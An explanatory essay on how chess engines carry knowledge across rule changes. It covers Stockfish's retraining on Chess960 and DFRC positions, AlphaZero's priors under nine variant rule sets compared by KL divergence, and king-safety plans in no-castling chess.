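| Standard, short | 36,614 | 36,152 | 62,242 | 1 | 1.03 |
| Standard, long | 8,007 | 7,749 | 13,108 | 3 | 1.09 |
| Chess960, short | 2,007 | 1,152 | 6,841 | 30 | 2.06 |
| Chess960, long | 1,192 | 726 | 8,082 | 16 | 2.08 |
| DFRC, short | 2,984 | 1,407 | 5,609 | 55 | 2.98 |
| DFRC, long | 2,215 | 1,042 | 6,743 | 41 | 3.64 |

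In a local test of standard chess, with both versions searching a fixed 25,000 positions per move, the new network gained 4.2 Elo, with a margin of error of 1.6. It became much better at shuffled positions without getting weaker in standard chess.

The developers credit the DFRC data for the gains in Chess960 and DFRC, but they changed the loss function in the same update. Stockfish's networks learn to predict a target of the form

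$$y = \lambda\, w(s) + (1 - \lambda)\, z,$$

where $s$ is the score that a search gave the position, $w(s)$ converts it into an expected result, and $z$ is how the game actually ended. The new version used a more accurate conversion. During this training run, $\lambda$ fell from 1 to 0.75, so the actual result gradually gained influence.

A better loss function should help in every kind of chess, but standard chess gained only a few points, so the data is the more likely cause of most of the difference. A network trained with the new loss but without the DFRC positions would have shown which change was responsible, but the update does not include one.

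The gain is larger in DFRC, plausibly because the two sides usually start with different back ranks. In Chess960 they start with the same one, so if the network misevaluates an unusual arrangement, the errors for White and Black largely cancel at the start. They don't cancel in DFRC, where one side has more cornered bishops than the other in 54% of the starting positions, for example. The same must often be true of other awkward arrangements that no one has written a penalty for.

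The 2022 source code still contains the cornered-bishop penalty, so the gains from retraining probably came from other patterns. One candidate is a king that starts on b1. In standard chess, a king on b1 has usually castled queenside and then moved over from c1, and the rook is no longer on a1. In Chess960, the king can start on b1 with a rook shut in on a1. Nobody appears to have worked out which patterns the new network learned. A simple test for the bishop pattern is to remove the penalty and play Chess960 with each network. The old network should lose strength, and the new one should lose little if it has learned the pattern.

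Stockfish 15.1 was the first official release with Chess960 positions in its training data. Its release note reports gains of up to 50 Elo in DFRC over version 15.

### Why more search did not help

The network's error with the cornered bishop comes from a gap in its training rather than a habit learned from standard chess, because no standard game contains the pattern. The patch is consistent with this explanation, since it adds one fact about the board and leaves the rest of the network's evaluation unchanged.

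Stockfish searches far more positions than AlphaZero or Lc0, but this did not make up for the gap in its evaluation. Its search can easily consider b3 without a policy network to suggest the move, but a shut-in bishop may do no visible harm for 20 or 30 moves. If the bishop is still in the corner at the end of a line, the network's score for that position doesn't account for the problem, and the search carries the error back to the current move. The search can detect the problem only if, within the lines it examines, the shut-in bishop leads to something the network does account for, such as the loss of a pawn.

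The retraining tests give little sign that the old network's errors mattered less with more search. With about six times as much time per game, the number of pairs won per pair lost stayed at about 2.1 in Chess960 and rose from 3.0 to 3.6 in DFRC. The Elo gain in Chess960 fell from 30 to 16, but draws also rose from 68% to 81%, and more draws shrink any Elo difference. The comparison is not exact, because the short tests used a slightly different scaling of the network's output.

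The gap did not stop Stockfish from winning its November 2020 Chess960 final against Lc0, which probably also played with a standard network.

### Stockfish 18 and its rivals

The developers removed the classical evaluation in July 2023. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* explains that the classical evaluation no longer mattered much for the engine's strength, and that the hope of drawing further ideas from it for the network had not worked out. The cornered bishop was one idea that did help the network, but only until the network was trained on Chess960 positions.

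Stockfish 18, released in 2026, is up to 46 Elo stronger than version 17. Its release note also mentions improvement in Chess960 but gives no separate Elo figure for it. The network now also receives inputs describing which pieces are under threat, and the project can now train on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Lc0.

Stockfish is no longer clearly ahead in shuffled chess. In *DFRC tournament (8 threads)*, the forum user Modern Times had ten engines play 1,530 games from DFRC positions in which White starts with an advantage of 0.90 to 1.20 pawns. Reckless 0.9.0 scored 64.2% and Stockfish 18 scored 63.7%, which is effectively a tie. In the same thread, Jouni Uski reported that Stockfish 18 lost a 200-game Chess960 match to Reckless, with 10 wins, 19 losses and 171 draws. The 16 Elo deficit is within the margin of error of 18, so it could be due to chance.

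In standard chess, Stockfish beat a newer version of Reckless 59–41 in the 2026 TCEC Superfinal, according to Chessdom. The contrast with the forum games might mean that Reckless handles shuffled positions better, but those games also used ordinary desktop processors, different openings and different engine versions, any of which could explain the difference.

Smaller projects have also trained on shuffled positions. The network described in *Stormphrax 1.0.0, implemented NNUE* (2023) was trained on DFRC games the engine played against itself using the previous network. It was the sixth in a series that began with random weights. Compared with a hand-written evaluation, it brought large gains in standard chess and even larger ones in Chess960, but this doesn't show how a network trained on standard chess would have done.

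Thomas Jahn's engine Leorik provides more direct evidence on whether Chess960 training weakens standard play. In December 2025, Jahn reported in *Devlog of Leorik* that adding a billion positions from Chess960 games to the training data did not hurt the network's standard play. Leorik's network is small, with 640 units in its hidden layer, so a trade-off between the two kinds of chess would have had a good chance of showing up. The released version uses a single network for both.

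Jahn also made the network treat mirror-image positions alike. When a player's king is on files e to h, the program flips the board left to right before computing that player's half of the input. This change alone gained about 20 Elo. In Chess960, it should also let the network apply what it learns about a bishop stuck on a1 to one stuck on h1, if the king has switched sides too.

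## AlphaZero retrained for nine rule changes, and how much opening theory carried over

Tomašev and colleagues kept the starting position and changed one rule at a time, whereas the Lc0 and Stockfish cases changed the starting position and left the rules almost the same. They trained a new AlphaZero network for each set of rules, and one for ordinary chess, which they call classical. They then measured how well the classical network's prior predicts the openings each retrained network favours.

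### One recipe for nine variants

| Variant | Rule change | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| No-castling | Nobody may castle | Fewer |
| No-castling (10) | Nobody may castle in the first 10 moves (20 plies) | Fewer |
| Pawn one square | Pawns move only one square at a time | Fewer |
| Stalemate=win | Stalemating the opponent wins instead of drawing | Same |
| Torpedo | Pawns may move one or two squares from anywhere | More |
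| Semi-torpedo | Pawns may move two squares from their first two ranks | More |
| Pawn-back | Pawns may step back one square, but not behind their starting rank | More |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns may also step one square sideways | More |
| Self-capture | Players may capture their own pieces | More |

Two of the variants also needed a change to the 50-move rule, which in ordinary chess allows a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A player whose pawns can move back and forth could avoid that draw forever, so pawn moves don't reset the count in Pawn-back, and sideways pawn moves don't reset it in Pawn-sideways.

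Every network trained from scratch for one million steps of 4,096 positions each, with AlphaZero's usual 800 search passes per move in the training games. The settings were the same for all variants. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, the shorter version of the study in *Communications of the ACM*, states the underlying assumption that if only the rules differ, differences between the games should come from the rules.

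To keep the training games varied, the program added random noise to the prior before each search. For the first 30 plies it also picked its moves at random, favouring those the search had visited most. The prior is trained on these games, so it gives some probability to every first move, even bad ones. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about networks trained in the same way.

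After training, each network played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move. It again picked the first 20 plies partly at random so that it wouldn't play nearly the same game each time. Tomašev and colleagues used these games to compare draw rates, count the new moves and estimate piece values. Kramnik reviewed the one-minute games and 200 more that began from well-known openings.

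In a reply that the grandmaster Karsten Müller posted under ChessBase's *AlphaZero/Kramnik* (2020), Kramnik wrote that AlphaZero's level was the same in every variant and that this had been "tested in several ways". The study is more tentative about whether the networks were equally strong, and it describes no such tests.

On the same page, Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster, doubted that the Stalemate=win network understood long-term endgame plans, and criticised a move in one of its published games. But the first version of the study had mislabelled that game, and a later version replaced it, so the game is poor evidence about the network.

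### How well the classical prior predicts new openings

A prior gives a probability to each move, so it also gives one to a whole opening. If an opening $\mathbf{s}$ passes through the positions $s_1, \dots, s_T$, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its moves:

$$p(\mathbf{s}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}).$$

Let $p$ be the variant's prior and $q$ the classical prior. Tomašev and colleagues sampled 10,000 openings from $p$, without any search, and used them to estimate the KL divergence

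$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p \,\|\, q] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{s} \sim p}\left[\log p(\mathbf{s}) - \log q(\mathbf{s})\right].$$

The divergence is zero if the two priors always agree, and large if the classical prior gives low probabilities to moves that the variant's prior favours. If the variant allows a move that is illegal in classical chess, $q(\mathbf{s})$ is zero for some openings and the divergence is infinite. This test of the classical prior therefore works for only four of the nine variants.

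| Variant | KL divergence (nats) | Variant's prior, per move | Classical prior, same moves | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalemate=win | 2.50 | 23% | 21% | 0.88 |
| No-castling (10) | 7.17 | 25% | 17% | 0.70 |
| No-castling | 13.19 | 25% | 13% | 0.52 |
| Pawn one square | 20.28 | 14% | 5% | 0.36 |

The last three columns convert the study's figures into geometric averages per ply, assuming that the divergence covers 20 plies, the length the study gives for its related measure of opening variety. For No-castling, 13.19 nats over 20 plies is 0.66 per ply, and $e^{-0.66} \approx 0.52$, so the classical prior gives the variant's moves about half as much probability as the variant's own prior does. Over all 20 plies, this difference compounds to a factor of about 500,000.

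The prior AlphaZero learned from classical chess predicts Stalemate=win openings almost as well as that variant's own prior. This makes sense because stalemates occur in endgames. Kramnik also thought the variant's openings and middlegames stayed very similar to those of classical chess.

For Pawn one square, the classical prior does little better than chance. It gives the variant's moves a probability of about 5%, compared with about 4% for a move chosen at random from all legal moves in an ordinary chess opening. The comparison is rough because the number of legal moves depends on the position.

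An average per ply also doesn't show where the priors differ. The No-castling figure would be the same if the classical prior matched the variant's prior exactly on 17 plies and gave the moves on the other three 1/81 as much probability, since $3 \ln 81 \approx 13.2$. A network like that would predict most of the opening well and fail badly at a few points, but the divergence alone can't distinguish it from one that differs slightly on every move.

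### How much of the difference is castling itself

The classical prior assigns some probability to moves that the variant forbids. If it gives castling a probability of 50% in some position, the other moves total only 50%, even if the classical network ranks them exactly as the retrained network does.

Let $b$ be the classical probability of all forbidden moves in a position, and let $q'$ be the classical prior after deleting those moves and rescaling the rest to add up to one. The divergence in that position then splits into two parts:

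$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p \,\|\, q] = -\log(1 - b) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p \,\|\, q'].$$

The first part comes only from the forbidden moves, and the second measures disagreement about the remaining moves. If castling has a probability of 50%, the first part is 0.69 nats.

This can happen several times in one opening. In an ordinary game a player castles once, and the option is gone. In a No-castling game, the squares between king and rook may stay empty for many moves, and the classical prior can put probability on castling every time. (This assumes that the classical network still received castling rights in its input, which the study does not specify.)

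However, castling is unlikely to account for the whole 13.19 nats. White needs three moves to clear the way, so neither player can castle before ply 7. Castling would need a probability of about 61% on each of the remaining 14 plies to produce the full figure.

No-castling (10) forbids castling for the first 20 plies, so the legal moves in that stretch are the same as in No-castling, but its divergence is only 7.17 nats. According to Kramnik, the lines that AlphaZero prefers in No-castling (10) still tend to include castling, but later. Keeping the king and rook at home and clearing the squares between them is therefore still useful.

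In such lines the classical prior probably gives castling at least as much probability as it does in No-castling lines, where kings often move early. If so, forbidden castling moves cannot explain the extra 6 nats in No-castling. The difference more likely comes from other moves, some of which lose their purpose when castling is forbidden. This is the best sign in the study that the classical prior still favors moves that prepare castling, although two separately trained networks would differ somewhat even under the same rules.

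Pawn one square forbids double pawn steps, which are among the most popular opening moves in ordinary chess. The classical prior gives d4 a probability of 38% on the first move. That alone adds $-\ln 0.62 \approx 0.48$ nats to the first ply, while the average over the opening is 1.01 nats per ply. Much of the 20.28-nat divergence could therefore come from moves that a program would delete anyway before letting the network play. Publishing the divergence with the forbidden moves deleted would show how much, and it needs no new training.

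### How many more moves to consider

Tomašev and colleagues also asked how many extra moves a classical player would have to consider in order to cover the variant player's choices. They first convert a prior into a number of candidate moves,

$$m = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right).$$

If a prior divides its probability equally among three moves, $m$ is 3. If it strongly prefers one of them, $m$ is closer to 1. They then combine the two priors by taking the larger probability for each move and rescaling:

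$$r_i = \frac{\max(p_i, q_i)}{\sum_j \max(p_j, q_j)}.$$

The number of extra candidates is $m_r - m_q$, the combined number minus the classical number.

Take a position with only two moves, where the classical prior is (0.8, 0.2) and the variant's prior is (0.5, 0.5). The KL divergence is

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} \approx 0.22 \text{ nats}.$$

The larger probabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, which rescale to about 0.62 and 0.38. This is equivalent to 1.95 candidate moves, compared with 1.65 for the classical prior alone. The classical player should therefore consider 0.30 extra moves, which means taking the second move more seriously.

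If the two priors are swapped, the classical player already considers both moves equally. The number of extra candidates is then slightly negative (−0.05), although the divergence is still 0.19 nats. The measure reflects moves that the classical player neglects, with no penalty for considering too many.

The number of added candidates is also a poor guide to which move the player would choose. Suppose the classical prior is (0.9, 0.1) and the variant's is (0.1, 0.9), so the classical top move is now wrong. This adds only 0.62 candidates, because there are still two moves to consider, but the divergence is 1.76 nats, eight times as high as in the first example. The divergence is the better warning for a search-free network, which plays its top move. The number of candidates may matter more for a program that searches, because search can correct the order of the moves it examines.

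The number of extra candidates can exceed the number in the variant's own prior, although Tomašev and colleagues state that it never can. Suppose both priors give 50% to the same move and spread the rest evenly over ten others, with no overlap between the two groups of ten. Each prior has 6.3 candidates, but the formula gives 7.6 extra ones. The mistake does not affect their reported results, which they calculated from sampled positions.

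In Pawn one square, the number of extra candidates is highest at the start and slowly falls as the pawns leave their starting rank. In Stalemate=win, it starts near zero and slowly rises, perhaps because some positions now lead to different endgame results. It also rises in Self-capture, where useful captures of one's own pieces probably become more common towards the middlegame.

### First moves and the reasons behind them

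The differences are clearest on the first move. In Pawn one square, the variant's prior gives 60% in total to moving the c-, d-, e- or h-pawn one square, while the classical prior gives these moves 13%. But the classical prior also includes double steps, which are illegal in this variant. Removing d4 and rescaling raises the 13% to 21%, and removing the other double steps would raise it further. The classical network may therefore choose better moves in this variant than the 13% suggests.

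Part of the plan behind d4 also carries over, since White still wants pawns in the centre but takes longer to get them there. In one of AlphaZero's main lines, White plays d3 on the first move and d4 on the fifth. In another, White plays d4 on the fourth move and c4 on the fifth. Kramnik found that the opening usually led to fairly typical middlegame positions, which fits the falling number of extra candidate moves.

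Some classical knowledge becomes misleading, though. In another main line of Pawn one square, Black has a knight on c5 and puts the other on a5, while White has pawns on a3 and b2. In ordinary chess this looks like a blunder, because the b-pawn can jump to b4 and attack both knights. Here the pawn can only move to b3, so the knights have time to move. A standard network might still avoid the knight move because of the b4 fork, but nobody has published the probability that the classical prior gives to it.

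Torpedo has the opposite effect on d4, raising its prior probability from 38% in classical chess to 66%. A standard network that opens with d4 would be playing the retrained network's most probable first move, if anything less often than the retrained network would.

The number of extra candidates on the first move of Torpedo is −1.8. A prior with 66% on one move has at most 5.2 candidates, even with the rest spread evenly over the other 19 moves. The classical networks that McGrath and colleagues trained had about 7 or 8. The classical player's candidates thus already include every important move in Torpedo, along with several that matter less there.

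### Variants that add moves

For the variants with extra moves, Tomašev and colleagues had to reverse the comparison, sampling classical openings and measuring how well each variant's prior predicts them.

| Variant | KL divergence (nats) | Variant's prior relative to the classical prior, per move |
|---|---|---|
| Stalemate=win | 2.59 | 0.88 |
| Self-capture | 5.24 | 0.77 |
| Semi-torpedo | 10.35 | 0.60 |
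| Pawn-back | 11.70 | 0.56 |
| Torpedo | 11.89 | 0.55 |
| Pawn-sideways | 24.23 | 0.30 |

These figures describe how well a retrained network would predict ordinary chess, not how well a standard network would do in the variant. The figures for Pawn-sideways (24.23) and Pawn one square (20.28) are therefore not directly comparable. Only Stalemate=win appears in both tables, because it has the same legal moves as classical chess, and its two figures are almost equal.

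Moves that are illegal in classical chess also inflate these figures, because the variant networks give them some probability. A Pawn-sideways network, for example, puts some of its probability on sideways pawn moves. Self-capture adds many legal moves, but players rarely use them, so the Self-capture network's prior stays close to the classical one.

To test a standard network in these variants, an experimenter could sample openings from the variant's prior, score the classical prior only on plies where the chosen move is legal in both games, and count the new moves separately. The score would be finite and would show whether the network still chooses well among moves that are legal in standard chess.

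### Old openings under new rules

Opening theory also includes judgments about which openings are good. Tomašev and colleagues tested four openings that strong players consider slightly dubious in ordinary chess. Each network played 1,000 games from each opening at one second per move. They excluded the Pawn one square variant because all four openings begin with double pawn steps.

In the King's Gambit, White offers a pawn on the second move to open the centre. This gave Black a substantial advantage in every variant tested, which matches the usual verdict on the opening. Alekhine's Defence, in which Black answers e4 by attacking the pawn with a knight, was worse for Black in all the variants than in classical chess.

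The other two openings depended more on the rules. The Chigorin Defence, in which Black develops a knight to c6 on the second move instead of supporting the pawn on d5, seems to lose in Pawn-sideways. In a smaller set of games at one minute per move, White won every game through a lasting strategic advantage rather than a quick tactic. A standard network could easily miss that advantage, because no single move need look like a mistake.

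The Dutch Defence, in which Black answers d4 with f5, was better for White in Torpedo and Stalemate=win than in classical chess. The Stalemate=win result is surprising, since that rule should hardly affect an opening. It may be due to how the games were produced. The networks always played their best move, and the games varied only because of the timing of parallel searches, so the 1,000 games mostly test one main line. If the Stalemate=win network happened to play a slightly worse line for Black than the classical network did, the results would differ even if the rule made no difference.

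### Two runs under the same rules

Two networks trained under identical rules also have different priors, because they start from different random weights and play different training games. Tomašev and colleagues report only one classical network, so they can't say how much of each divergence comes from this variation between training runs.

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero on ordinary chess several times, also for one million steps. They compared the priors in the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which White's bishop goes to b5 on the third move. Black's two main replies are a knight move to f6, called the Berlin Defence, and a pawn move to a6.

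| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

Many experts consider the two replies equally good, but each network strongly prefers one of them. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the study, reports many other preferences that were "not stable over different training runs". So when a standard network and a retrained agent choose different moves, the rule change may not be the cause.

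In this one position, run 2 diverges from run 1 by about 2.5 nats, as much as the whole opening contributes for Stalemate=win. The position adds less than that to an average over all openings, because many of them never reach the Ruy Lopez. But a disagreement there also leads to later positions that the other network has rarely played, which may add more divergence.

McGrath and colleagues found that in three of their AlphaZero training runs on classical chess, the network's prior over first moves was as varied as an even choice among 6.8, 7.0 and 8.1 candidate moves. Because runs under the same rules differed by more than one candidate move, a difference of one between a variant and classical chess could be chance.

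The stalemate=win network gives a rough idea of how far two classical runs might diverge. Its rule change should matter little in the first 20 plies, so most of its 2.50-nat divergence from the study's classical network may be variation between runs. However, both networks favour the Berlin Defence, and two classical runs that disagreed about it would probably diverge more.

The figures for No-castling and Pawn one square are so large that the rule changes very likely account for most of them. The 7.17 nats for No-castling (10) and the 5.24 nats for Self-capture are harder to interpret. If DeepMind still has the networks from the later study, it could compute the divergence between each pair of classical runs without training new ones.

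### Priors are not games

All of these comparisons use the prior alone, without search, which can compensate for a poor prior. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) estimates that AlphaZero is about 1,000 Elo weaker without search. In a variant, the full program would also rely on the classical value network, which the KL comparison does not test.

Tomašev and colleagues did not have their classical network play whole games under a variant's rules. The match design that Soemers and colleagues used for Hex and Misère Hex would work here. The classical network would play No-castling chess against the network trained for it, with both sides choosing moves from the prior alone in one match and using 800 search passes per move in another. A match between two separately trained No-castling networks would show how much two training runs can differ in strength under the same rules.

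Outsiders can't run this match with the original networks because DeepMind has not released them. McGrath and colleagues wrote in 2022 that sharing AlphaZero's code and network weights was technically infeasible. Lc0's standard networks are public and could play the classical side, but someone would first have to train a comparable Lc0 network on no-castling chess.

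## King safety and openings when castling is abolished

AlphaZero retrained without castling still gets its king to safety, though by several routes and often late. It also plays some openings from ordinary chess almost move for move, although it never trained on that game. So when a standard network plays a familiar opening move in no-castling chess, this is weak evidence that it is carrying over what it learned from ordinary chess.

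In chess notation, a capital letter stands for the piece that moves (K for king, Q for queen, R for rook, B for bishop and N for knight), and a move without a capital letter is a pawn move. An x marks a capture and a plus sign marks a check. Three dots come before a move by Black, and O-O means castling towards the h-file.

### The end of the Berlin Defence

In ordinary chess, AlphaZero's main answer to 1.e4 in the variants study is the Berlin Defence (1...e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 Nf6). White usually replies 4.O-O, and the line continues 4...Nxe4 5.Re1 Nd6 6.Nxe5 Nxe5 7.Bf1 Be7 8.Rxe5 O-O to a drawish position.

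Both players need castling here. White can let Black take the pawn on e4 because the castled rook goes to e1 on the next move and wins a pawn back along the open e-file. Black's king, at the other end of that file, escapes by castling on move 8. Without castling, White's king occupies the square the rook needs, and Black's king has no quick way off the file.

Tomašev and colleagues compared the variety of openings with and without castling, using the entropy of the prior over 20 plies:

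$$\mathcal{H} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{s} \sim p}\left[-\log p(\mathbf{s})\right].$$

The entropy is low when the prior concentrates on a few openings $\mathbf{s}$. $e^{\mathcal{H}}$ is the number of equally likely openings that would have the same entropy.

| Openings | Classical (nats) | No-castling (nats) | Equivalent number of openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1.e4 | 23.72 | 27.42 | 40 times as many |
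| After 1.Nf3 | 29.54 | 28.40 | A third as many |
| From the starting position | 28.58 | 27.65 | 40% as many |

Abolishing castling makes play after 1.e4 much less predictable, but it doesn't make openings more varied overall. From the starting position, the no-castling network has the lowest entropy of the networks for the ten rule sets in the study. The main change is that the gap in variety between first moves narrows. In ordinary chess, AlphaZero considers about 340 times as many openings after 1.Nf3 as after 1.e4, but without castling it considers fewer than three times as many.

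Tomašev and colleagues suggest two reasons for the wider choice after 1.e4. Black may find it harder to neutralise White's initiative, or there may be more good defences. White's score in games at one second per move rises from 51.8% to 53.3% without castling, which fits the first reason, but these figures cover all openings, not only 1.e4.

Part of the increase may also come from the choice of classical network for the comparison. Half of the networks that McGrath and colleagues trained preferred 3...a6 to the Berlin, and such a network could have had a different entropy after 1.e4.

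It is hard to guess which openings suffer without castling. In AlphaZero's games with the King's Gambit, White had somewhat better winning chances without castling than with it. One line of this opening, which the Italian player Polerio analysed in the 16th century, runs 1.e4 e5 2.f4 exf4 3.Nf3 g5 4.Bc4 g4 5.O-O. The Spectator argues that this line would lose much of its force if White couldn't castle, and that may still be true of this particular line.

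### Walking the king to safety

The main line that Tomašev and colleagues give for AlphaZero after 1.d4 begins 1...d5 2.c4 e6 3.Nc3 c5 4.cxd5 exd5. White then develops with 5.Nf3, 6.g3 and 7.Bg2, while Black brings out both knights and plays 7...h6. Apart from Black's last move, this is the usual form of the Tarrasch Defence, and in ordinary chess White would now castle. AlphaZero plays 8.Kf1. After 8...Be6 9.Bf4 Rc8 10.h4, the position is:

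```
8   . . r q k b . r
7   p p . . . p p .
6   . . n . b n . p
5   . . p p . . . .
4   . . . P . B . P
3   . . N . . N P .
2   P P . . P P B .
1   R . . Q . K . R

    a b c d e f g h
```

In ordinary chess, 6.g3 and 7.Bg2 prepare castling. In no-castling chess, these moves are still useful because the bishop and the pawns around it shelter the king on f1. The king cuts off the rook on h1 from the rest of the first rank, but after 10.h4 the rook can leave through h2 or h3.

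Exchanges in the centre bring the bishop from g2 to e4 by move 17, which allows 18.Kg2, and 19.Qe2 then connects the rooks on c1 and h1. White has used two king moves, ten moves apart, to achieve what castling normally does.

AlphaZero's games and Kramnik's comments on them include several other routes to king safety. Once White has developed the pieces in the way, castling would take one move if it were allowed. The table counts the king, rook and pawn moves in each route from that point.

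| Route for White | Moves | Where the h1 rook can go |
|---|---|---|
| Kf1, then Kg2 once that square is free | 2 | Along the first rank |
| f3, Kf2 | 2 | Along the first rank |
| Ke2, Re1, Kf1 | 3 | Already on e1 |
| f4, Rf1, Kf2, Kg1 | 4 | Already on f1, as after castling |
| h4, Kf1, Kg1, Rh3 | 4 | Along the third rank |

The last route explains the early h-pawn moves in many of these games. The h-pawn usually stays near the king to protect it in ordinary chess, but without castling, the h-file is the quickest way out for a rook shut in behind its king.

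*Vladimir Kramnik proposes an exciting chess variant!* (Shah, 2019) includes a no-castling AlphaZero game with Kramnik's notes. AlphaZero had to start from the Queen's Gambit Accepted (1.d4 d5 2.c4 dxc4), and it continued 3.e3 e6 4.Bxc4 c5 5.Nf3 a6. White would normally castle here, but AlphaZero played 6.h4. Black replied 6...h5 to stop White from pushing the pawn again and bringing the rook to h4. White's king reached g1 on move 13, and the rook came out to h3 on move 17. Kramnik found 6.h4 natural but thought Ke2, Re1 and Kf1 even more logical.

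In the same game, Black's bishop gave check from b4 on move 9, and White answered 10.Kf1, where the king was heading anyway. In ordinary chess, White would usually block such a check, because moving the king permanently gives up the right to castle.

The king can also help in the centre. In an AlphaZero game posted in the forum thread *AlphaZero No Castling Chess* (Ros, 2019), Black met 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6 3.Nc3 c5 4.d5 exd5 5.cxd5 with 5...Qe7. White's 6.Qa4 pinned the pawn on d7 to the king on e8, so Black unpinned it with 6...Kd8 and then played 7...d6. A player who still hoped to castle would hesitate to move the king. Black lost, so the game isn't good evidence that the idea works.

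### A known Sicilian from an agent that never saw one

After 1.e4, AlphaZero's main line without castling is the Sveshnikov Variation of the Sicilian Defence, which grandmasters have played for decades. It begins 1...c5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Nc3 Nf6, and White opens the centre with 4.d4 cxd4 5.Nxd4. After 5...e6, the knight on d4 jumps to b5, and Black drives it back to a3 with 6...d6 7.Bf4 e5 8.Bg5 a6. Black then plays 9...b5, White puts the other knight on d5, and after 10...Be7 White gives up a bishop for the knight on f6 (11.Bxf6 Bxf6). The experimenters fixed only 1.e4, so AlphaZero found the other 21 plies.

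The retrained agent also plays these moves, so they must have reasons that still apply without castling, though an observer would probably attribute them to habit if a standard network played them in a no-castling game. One likely reason is the square d5, which Black's pawns can no longer protect after 7...e5. White puts a knight there and exchanges the black knight that was guarding it. None of this involves castling, and in ordinary chess neither player would normally have castled by this point.

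The line continues 12.c4 Ne7 13.Nxf6+ gxf6, which breaks up the pawns on the side where Black would like to castle. In ordinary chess this is a drawback, but in no-castling chess it leaves g7 free for the king. Black plays 15...Kf8 and 16...Kg7, then moves the rook from h8 to d8 on move 19.

In the other lines, too, ordinary theory holds until about the move on which a player would normally castle. The Berlin fails on move 4, the Queen's Gambit Accepted changes on move 6 and the Tarrasch on move 8. These are only a few examples, and the published ones may be more instructive than most. A proper check would compare, across many openings, the move on which players usually castle with the move on which the no-castling prior first departs from the classical one.

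In an assessment included in the study by Tomašev and colleagues, Kramnik says that the general rules of developing pieces and protecting the king still hold, and that late middlegames and endgames stay the same. He thinks most specific openings no longer apply, because castling is usually part of them. The Sveshnikov line suggests that an opening can keep its earlier moves even when it loses its later ones.

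He also expects active pieces and the initiative to matter more than in ordinary chess, because both kings are harder to protect. In the interview with Shah, he adds that exchanging queens often fails to calm the game. He leaves open whether a player should move the king to safety first or develop all the pieces first, and guesses that general standards for such questions would take 30 or 40 years to emerge.

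### When castling is only delayed

The No-castling (10) variant allows castling from move 11. The table shows what happens to the kings in the 20-move main lines of both variants.

| First move | No-castling: first king move | No-castling (10): castling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.e4 | White none, Black move 15 | White move 12, Black move 11 |
| 1.d4 | White move 8, Black none | White move 17, Black none |
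| 1.c4 | White move 20, Black move 9 | White move 14, Black move 14 |

If a standard network's king is still on e1 after 14 moves, that is weak evidence of a habit carried over from standard chess, because four of the six kings in the retrained agent's main lines without castling are also still on their starting squares at that point. The retrained agent cannot have this habit, so a test based only on counting unmoved kings would give a false positive.

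In No-castling (10), by contrast, castling comes late because the rules forbid it for the first ten moves. After 1.e4 e5 2.Bc4 Nc6 3.Nf3 Nf6, the squares between White's king and rook are clear, and White could castle on move 4 under ordinary rules. AlphaZero instead moves its queen, pawns and other knight for the next eight moves, then castles on move 12.

Only No-castling (10) gives players a reason to prepare castling during the first ten moves, so its agent is a useful control. A move that it often plays and the No-castling agent rarely plays is probably a castling preparation, even if it doesn't look like one. A bishop or knight move that both agents often play is probably just good development.

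AlphaZero doesn't always castle soon after it first can. In one sample game, White castled queenside on move 23, long after the queens had left the board. The experimenters had picked the first ten moves of that game partly at random, so it is weaker evidence of AlphaZero's preferences than the main lines are.

### Grandmasters with the old habits

Human players are also trained on standard chess. They know castling is illegal, but they still make moves that suit ordinary chess better.

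*The first ever no castling chess tournament results in 89 decisive games* (Shah, 2020) reports on a blitz event in Chennai with 13 young Indian players with an average rating of 2457. A deciding game between Arjun Kalyan and D. Gukesh began 1.d4 d5 2.c4 c6 3.Nc3 Nf6 4.Nf3. Tomašev and colleagues call White's fourth move an imprecision, although it is one of the most natural in chess.

AlphaZero prefers 4.e3, followed by moving the knight to e2, which keeps f3 free for a pawn. White then plays f3 and Kf2. The king now has a pawn in front of it and is off the first rank, so the h1 rook can go straight to d1. With a knight already on f3, White would have to move it again to build this shelter.

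But AlphaZero puts a knight on f3 in all three of its main lines without castling. In the Tarrasch line, the bishop goes to g2 and the king to f1, so White doesn't need a pawn on f3. Nf3 can be a good move in one opening and a leftover from standard chess in another, and counting how often a network plays it would not distinguish the two.

Both players then mistimed their king moves. On move 7, when Black would ordinarily castle, Gukesh played 7...b6. AlphaZero would have played 7...h5 and moved the king to f8 and g8 over the next two moves. On move 10, Kalyan pushed a pawn to e4, whereas AlphaZero would have played 10.Kf1. In AlphaZero's line, both sides then advance their h-pawns and move their rooks to h3 and h6.

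Kalyan won after sacrificing a bishop on move 18 to open lines towards Black's king on e8. According to Shah, Black would have been better in the same position in ordinary chess, because he could have castled out of danger. That fits a judgment carried over from ordinary chess, but the game also contained errors of a kind that players with a few minutes for the whole game make in ordinary chess too. AlphaZero's assessment had gone from winning for White after Black's 13th move to better for Black after White's 16th.

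Boris Gelfand and Kramnik also played two exhibition games in Chennai. In the one Kramnik won, Gelfand opened with 1.f4. This move is slightly dubious in ordinary chess, but Kramnik thinks it may be one of the better ones without castling, since it lets the king leave through f2. Kramnik replied 1...h5. After 2.Nf3 e6 3.e3 Nf6, Gelfand played the normal-looking 4.b3, which AlphaZero evaluates as slightly better for Black. In its suggested line from there, White plays Rf1, Kf2 and Kg1, which puts the king and rook where castling would have put them.

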